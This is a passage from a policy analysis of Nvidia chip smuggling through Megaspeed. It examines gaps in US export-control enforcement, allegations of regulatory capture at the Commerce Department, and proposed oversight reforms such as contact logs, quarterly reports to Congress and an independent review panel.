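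Nvidia had facts about Megaspeed's ownership and revenue in 2023, but it was the Commerce Department that became suspicious, in 2024. A licence requirement would have given officials the same facts earlier. The November 2026 rule introduced one for most sales to Singapore and Malaysia, and BIS now expects exporters to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership of data centres that use the chips. Officials could still approve sales to a well-disguised front company. But reporters traced Megaspeed's Chinese connections through corporate records, so a licensing officer with enough time could probably have done the same.

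The refused inspection shows the clearest gap in the reporting rules. Nvidia knew about the refusal at once but had no general duty to tell BIS. Location checks would not have filled this gap, because the chips were in crates. BIS could require sellers to report any refused inspection at a large site within a few days. The report would only need to state when the seller's staff came and what they could not see, without accusing the customer of smuggling. BIS could then name some serial numbers and ask the owner to present those chips, or send an auditor with a contractual right to open the crates.

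A report would also have let BIS warn the server makers, but BIS did not need to wait for one, because its own agents had visited Megaspeed in June 2025. That summer it could have sent private red-flag letters, or an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for further sales. It did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 17 months after the visit. BIS may have delayed partly to protect a criminal investigation, but it can require a licence without proof of a crime. The chips that arrived during the delay, in November 2025, were worth more than three times BIS's annual budget.

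The incorrect count was the easiest problem to catch. BIS could have asked the server makers for their own sales records and compared them with Nvidia's list and Malaysian import data. If any chips were sold in November 2025, the register that Grunewald and Fist propose would have given BIS their serial numbers by 31 December. Bloomberg's report on the imports came out almost a year later.

Checking the list of eight data centres would have been even easier. The shortage of BIS officers in the region limited site visits, but an official could have telephoned the operators and asked whether they housed any Megaspeed machines. Two would apparently have said no.

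Landlords could also have done more. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) reported in April that Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, had replaced Megaspeed with another tenant at its Malaysian site. A second landlord, DayOne, dropped Speedmatrix after the November listing. DayOne had rented Speedmatrix 18 megawatts of capacity, according to Free Malaysia Today's *DayOne cuts ties with Malaysian Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs* (2026). That is enough to run roughly 12,000 H100-generation chips. Miti has also urged other data centres to avoid the listed companies.

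Landlords understandably want such a tenant to leave, but an eviction forces the tenant to move its machines while investigators are still trying to locate them. BIS and the Malaysian government could ask a landlord to notify them before the servers are moved, so that an inspector can record the serial numbers and the next address. They would also have to assure the landlord that it will not be punished for housing the machines while it waits for the inspector.

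## When the regulator serves the industry

Even if Nvidia had reported the crates its staff could not open, the report would have helped only if BIS was willing to act on it. In November and December 2026, former officials alleged that political appointees at the Commerce Department had held back investigations involving Nvidia's chips. Some critics see this as regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public, though that is hard to prove.

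### What would prove capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule may be worth millions to a few firms and cost everybody else a few cents each, so the firms organise and offer politicians money and votes, while hardly anyone else notices. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to set higher limits where farmers relied on trucks, and lower limits where railways had more short-distance business to lose.

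Many of Stigler's examples were industries that wanted rules to keep out competitors, whereas chip exporters mostly want weaker rules. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls the weakening of rules for an industry's benefit "corrosive capture". The imbalance Stigler described still applies, because one large order can earn a seller tens of millions of dollars, while the harm to national security is spread across the whole country and may take years to appear.

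Carpenter and the historian David Moss complain in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a 2014 book, that scholars are too quick to infer capture from any decision an industry likes. They would require an accuser to do three things:

1. Say what the public interest requires, in terms that others can dispute.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry sought this change, and that its actions plausibly caused much of it.

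Companies can capture a regulator by funding campaigns, hiring former officials and calling the people in charge. A regulator can also be captured because it depends on the industry for information. If Nvidia is BIS's only source on who buys Nvidia's chips and what checks those buyers will tolerate, BIS may come to see the trade as Nvidia does, even if nobody offers a favour.

Partnership makes this dependence more likely because it is meant to let officials use what companies know. Ayres and Braithwaite, who proposed the enforcement pyramid, recognised that a regulator needs long relationships, discretion and some trust to persuade firms to obey, and that these also give firms the chance to win over the regulator.

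### What the former officials allege

In November 2026, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* reported that some former officials accused the Commerce Department of failing to act on evidence of smuggling. They also described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under its secretary, Howard Lutnick.

On 3 December, CBS News published more specific allegations in *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*. According to the extract in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China almost stopped in 2025. One former official said that "cases died inside Commerce." Investigators reportedly became so frustrated by interference from Lutnick and others that they began taking cases to the FBI.

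Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations "completely false", according to Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026). The accusers may have grievances against a boss they disliked, and CBS did not name the official it quoted. But investigators rarely like to hand their cases to another agency. This part of the story should also be easy to check, because the FBI would have records of when the cases arrived and who brought them.

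### The call to Jeffrey Kessler

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, reports to Lutnick. In late summer 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called Kessler to ask whether BIS had played a part in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang, Megaspeed's chief executive, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Stanciuc summarises.

Weeks after Teter called Kessler, someone at Commerce told the agents investigating Megaspeed to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg and The New York Times, adds that the agents received a separate order not to name Megaspeed in communications outside the department. Commerce has not said who gave the instruction about Nvidia, or whether either order slowed the case.

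In August 2025 Teter also emailed the agents to say that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined to meet him and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep following the rules strictly, according to New York Times reporting cited in Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026). Some officials thought that Kessler's dealings with Nvidia had broken government procedure and might taint the case. The investigation moved to the Justice Department late in the year because of that fear, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026).

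Nvidia says Teter contacted the department to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal shipments. A Commerce official said Kessler never directed the agents to share information with Nvidia, and a BIS spokesman said the bureau's enforcement was at an all-time high. Teter has denied claims of intimidation and says he acted in Nvidia's interests, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026). He also testified that he learned of Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang only in November 2026, which, if true, means he was not calling Kessler to protect that relationship.

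A lawyer could have had a good reason to ask about the detention, since Nvidia needed to know whether it could keep supplying Megaspeed. But a small reseller with the same question could not have called the head of BIS. The instruction to the agents is also ambiguous, because a single point of contact can stop agents from accidentally revealing too much. Still, it was unwise to choose the political appointee whom the company's lawyer had been calling.

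If the newspaper's account is right, the transfer to Justice was an attempt to protect the case from improper influence, which is nearly the opposite of regulatory capture. The transfer still delayed the investigators, because Justice first asked Commerce to pause its work.

### Does the evidence meet the test?

People disagree about whether selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China serves the public interest, but hardly anybody defends smuggling. Senators from both parties, the Trump administration and Nvidia all say they want to stop it. Someone who accuses BIS of serving the industry can therefore use a modest standard of the public interest, that BIS should promptly investigate good evidence of diversion, whichever company made or sold the chips.

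The evidence that BIS fell short of this standard is substantial but incomplete. In a joint statement with Commerce, the Department of Justice (2026) responded that the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations, and that Commerce's export penalties had risen eighteen-fold over the Biden administration's. These figures do not disprove the former officials' claim. Justice brings the criminal charges, so the number of defendants could be just as high if Commerce's investigators had gone to the FBI because their own department would not support them. The penalty total covers all kinds of exports, including $252.5 million that Applied Materials paid over exports of chipmaking machines. The number of AI chip investigations that BIS had open each month, and how long each went without activity, would be better evidence.

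Teter led Nvidia's $10 million lobbying campaign for chip sales to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. Its sources said he spoke with officials, including Lutnick, several times a day. But a campaign for legal sales does not show that Nvidia asked anyone to stop a smuggling investigation. YAC News points out that the order of events does not prove that Teter's call led to the instruction, or that the instruction changed any decision in the case.

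The public evidence therefore gives reason to suspect capture, but it does not yet show that Nvidia caused the alleged delays. If Lutnick did interfere, he may have had reasons of his own.

### Nvidia's part in writing the licence terms

The evidence of Nvidia's influence on the licences for China is better, because Teter described it under oath. AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026) reports that Teter, at Kessler's request, helped negotiate the conditions for H200 sales. He sent draft terms to Chinese customers, including ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, then combined their edits and passed them to American officials. *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) says he also joined a call with several US agencies to discuss which conditions the buyers would accept.

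Kessler asked for this help because he wanted one set of terms, and Nvidia could best find out what its customers would agree to. But a buyer who dislikes a check has an incentive to call it unacceptable, and officials who hear the objection only through the seller cannot easily tell whether the buyer is bluffing.

One congressman asked about a reported Nvidia proposal to apply some customer-screening rules only to purchases of $1 billion or more. Teter could not recall the final threshold, but said detailed checks on smaller users might make cloud companies reject the terms. At about $50,000 per chip, the price in the 2024 Malaysian order, a $1 billion threshold would exempt an order of almost 20,000 chips.

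Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, and they should when writing technical rules. When BIS invites public comments on a rule, critics can read what the companies wrote and reply. But in this case, the Chinese companies that the checks would cover commented privately, through a seller that wanted their business.

Teter also said he knew of no checks inside China to confirm that authorised customers were using the H200s Nvidia had delivered. He did not think Nvidia's location-tracking tool was well suited to that older generation of chips. The harm so far is probably small, because Nvidia shipped relatively few H200s before shipments stopped.

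### The government's share of chip sales

The government also stands to earn money from the sales it regulates. In 2025 the administration expected Nvidia to pay it 15% of the revenue from certain sales to China of the H20, a less powerful chip. Nvidia refused to pay without a legal requirement, and paid nothing on the small number it shipped. For the H200, President Trump considered shares from 5% to 25%. According to Teter, Huang told him that 25% would make the sales unviable.

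In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% import tariff on certain advanced chips, including the H200. Because the licences require testing by an American laboratory, H200s made in Taiwan would normally enter the United States on their way to China and incur the tariff. On chips worth $1 billion, the government would collect $250 million, more than BIS's annual budget.

This revenue could make officials reluctant to punish a seller. Suppose a company is due to ship $4 billion worth of licensed chips to China next year, which would bring in $1 billion in tariffs. BIS then discovers that the company recklessly sold $100 million worth of servers to a smuggler. The maximum civil penalty is $200 million, but suspending the company's China licences for a year would cost the government that $1 billion. Officials who cared about revenue would prefer a fine to a suspension, even if only a suspension would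 change the company's behaviour. They might also resist stricter checks on Chinese buyers, which could reduce sales.

Smuggled chips generate no tariff revenue on their way to China, so a government that wanted the revenue would have some reason to catch smugglers. This incentive applies mainly to chips that China can buy legally, and many smugglers deal in newer models that it cannot buy legally. The government's financial stake probably explains little of what happened in 2025, when it received nothing from the H20 sales, but the stake would matter more if licensed sales became large.

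### Other explanations for the delays

Officials may have delayed cases to protect trade talks with China. The United States suspended its restrictions on listed companies' subsidiaries in November 2025 as part of a truce, and penalising a company that served Alibaba could have upset the talks. But Raw Story's *'Total breakdown'* (2026) reports that Lutnick failed to act on Trump's repeated orders to stop AI chips from reaching China through Southeast Asia. If that is true, it counts against the idea that Commerce was slow because the White House wanted it to be.

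Some officials sincerely believe that chip exports serve American interests. According to Teter, Huang thought the H200 could help Nvidia compete with Huawei in China, and an official might reason that Huawei loses a customer whenever a Chinese developer uses Nvidia's chips. This is a respectable argument for granting licences but a poor reason to neglect smuggling. Still, an official who thinks the chips do little harm may give smuggling cases a low priority.

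Even sincere officials can be captured. The legal scholar James Kwak argues in Carpenter and Moss's book that regulators can absorb an industry's views through friendship, shared background and respect for successful people, which Kwak calls "cultural capture". An official who speaks with Nvidia's lawyer several times a day and with researchers who study smuggling twice a year will probably hear the industry's arguments more often.

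A simpler explanation is that BIS had too few people. It had only a handful of officers in Asia, and it has lost most of its experienced senior staff. Staff shortages would slow investigations of every kind but would not explain why someone told agents to clear their contacts with Nvidia through Kessler. The complaints about micromanagement also suggest that cases may have been delayed because the secretary insisted on making too many of the decisions.

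These explanations can be partly true at the same time, but they predict different things about Commerce's records.

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Capture by Nvidia | Cases about Nvidia's chips stalled while similar cases about other companies continued, and officials' messages mention Nvidia's requests |
| Trade diplomacy | China cases stalled whichever company was involved, and the delays followed the timetable of the talks |
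| Belief in exports | Officials argued for leniency on its merits, and were just as lenient with small exporters that had no lobbyists |
| Too few staff | Cases about Russia and Iran slowed too, and those with the most work left to do slowed most |
| Micromanagement | All kinds of decisions waited for the secretary's approval |

An auditor could start by comparing how often different kinds of cases move forward. Suppose that 60% of BIS's investigations used to move forward within six months, and that in 2025 the share fell to 50% for cases about Russia, 40% for China cases that did not involve Nvidia, and 10% for cases about Nvidia's chips. A staff shortage might explain the 10-point fall in the Russia cases, and trade diplomacy might explain a further 10 points in the China cases. That would leave 30 points of the fall in the Nvidia cases unexplained. The auditor would still have to rule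 out other differences, such as Nvidia cases being more complicated, and would need emails, calendars and telephone records to establish whether Nvidia caused the gap.

### The congressional inquiries

Congress can demand these records. Two House committees have already questioned Huang and Teter. At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing with Huang, chairman Tim Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all related documents, according to Hendrix. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he fails to appear (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*).

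Lutnick is due to testify under oath on 17 December and has said he looks forward to "clearing the air" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December*). Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, said something had gone "badly wrong" inside the Commerce Department. Other lawmakers have suggested taking away Lutnick's authority over export controls, withholding money from the department or removing him from office (Mollman, 2026, *Howard Lutnick’s Nvidia testimony*). A White House official said Trump had complete confidence in him.

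Democrats take control of both chambers in January, so the inquiries will probably continue. Lawmakers will learn more from documents than from memories of phone calls. The most useful documents would be the written instruction about contact with Nvidia, any notes Kessler took of Teter's call, and the history of each stalled case.

### Giving outsiders the regulator's information

Ayres and Braithwaite propose to remedy capture by bringing a public-interest group into the relationship between the regulator and the company. The group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations, and could prosecute a violation if the regulator would not. Rival groups would compete for the role, so a company that won over one group could not be sure of keeping its influence.

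Chip controls would require a more cautious version, because BIS's files contain intelligence, the names of suspects and Nvidia's customer lists, and the law restricts who can see them. Congress could appoint a small panel of people with security clearances and no financial ties to the chip industry, such as a former prosecutor, a chip engineer and a researcher who studies smuggling. Short terms would make them harder for the industry to win over. Every three months the panel would review a sample of investigations that BIS had closed or left idle, and report to the committees that oversee BIS. If dozens of Nvidia cases did stall in 2025, such a panel could have noticed within months.

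The panel should not have the power to prosecute. A prosecution by outsiders could expose secret evidence or interfere with a criminal case, as could the private suits that some whistleblower laws allow.

### Recording contacts

BIS could log every contact between a company and a senior official about an open investigation, including the date, who took part, what the company asked for and what the official did next. The Federal Communications Commission already requires people who lobby it on many pending decisions to file a summary for the public record. Contacts about export investigations would have to stay confidential for longer, but BIS could send the log to the Commerce Department's inspector general immediately.

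A log would have made it much easier to judge Teter's call. If it had shown that Teter asked only about the detention and that Kessler revealed nothing, Kessler would have had a good defence. It would also have shown whether the instruction to the agents came from Kessler or somebody else. Officials could avoid the log by using private telephones, but they would then have to explain why they hid the contact.

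BIS should also keep political appointees from arranging a company's access to agents who are investigating its customers. Nvidia could offer the agents information directly and raise its policy views with another office.

### Separating promotion from enforcement

The Secretary of Commerce is responsible for both promoting American exports and punishing illegal ones. A secretary who helps Nvidia win customers abroad may not want to investigate those customers. The government has separated conflicting roles before. Until 2010, the Minerals Management Service both collected the government's oil revenue and enforced safety rules on offshore drilling rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster that year, the Interior Department divided these jobs between separate bodies.

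Congress could move export enforcement to the Justice Department, or make BIS an independent agency. Justice already handles the criminal side of the Megaspeed case. But a move would take months or years, and could separate the investigators from the licensing officers who understand the chips. It would also do little if the pressure came from the White House, since the president can direct the Justice Department too. It would be quicker to let BIS's head of enforcement, preferably a career official, open and continue investigations without the commerce secretary's approval.

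### Inspectors general and reports to Congress

An inspector general can read internal emails and interview staff without the secretary's permission. Commerce's inspector general has already audited BIS's end-use checks twice in 2026, and could compare the stalled cases as described above. But such reviews usually come too late to save the case, and the president can dismiss inspectors general, as Trump did with more than a dozen in January 2025.

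Regular reports to Congress would reveal problems sooner. Every three months, BIS could report how many chip investigations it had opened, closed and sent to the Justice Department, and how many had been idle for more than 90 days. A political appointee who stopped or delayed a case would have to give the senior members of both parties a confidential written reason. The Justice Department has a similar rule for special counsels, who investigate politically sensitive cases. When a special counsel finishes, the attorney general must tell Congress about any step the counsel proposed and the attorney general blocked. The attorney general can still block a step, but the rule makes it harder to do so quietly.

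BIS needs sources of information other than Nvidia, such as server makers' sales records, landlords, customs data and its own engineers, because transparency will not end its dependence on what Nvidia tells it. Nvidia's list of Megaspeed's chips was 50,000 short, and reporters found the error without access to Nvidia's files. Dealing with many companies also protects BIS better than relying on one, because rivals and suppliers are less likely to make the same mistake or tell the same lie.

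### Officials who are afraid to talk

After a scandal like this one, officials may decide it is safest to avoid companies altogether. The agents who declined to meet Teter were probably right, because the request came with their boss's name attached. But if every agent refuses every meeting with Nvidia, BIS will lose information it cannot get elsewhere. An agent in regular contact with Nvidia's compliance staff might have heard about the closed crates in Malaysia.

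Officials have stronger reasons to avoid contact with companies than to seek it. The press may report on an agent who takes a call that looks improper, but probably nobody will notice if an agent doesn't answer a server maker's question about a strange new customer. The server maker may then ship the order because it has heard nothing.

BIS can make its contact with companies safer with a few rules. Two officials should attend each meeting and write a summary the same day. They can take any information the company offers, but should not discuss the state of an investigation unless they have decided that doing so will help the case. BIS could also report to Congress how long it takes to answer companies' questions, so that lawmakers can see when officials are avoiding companies as well as when they are too close to them.
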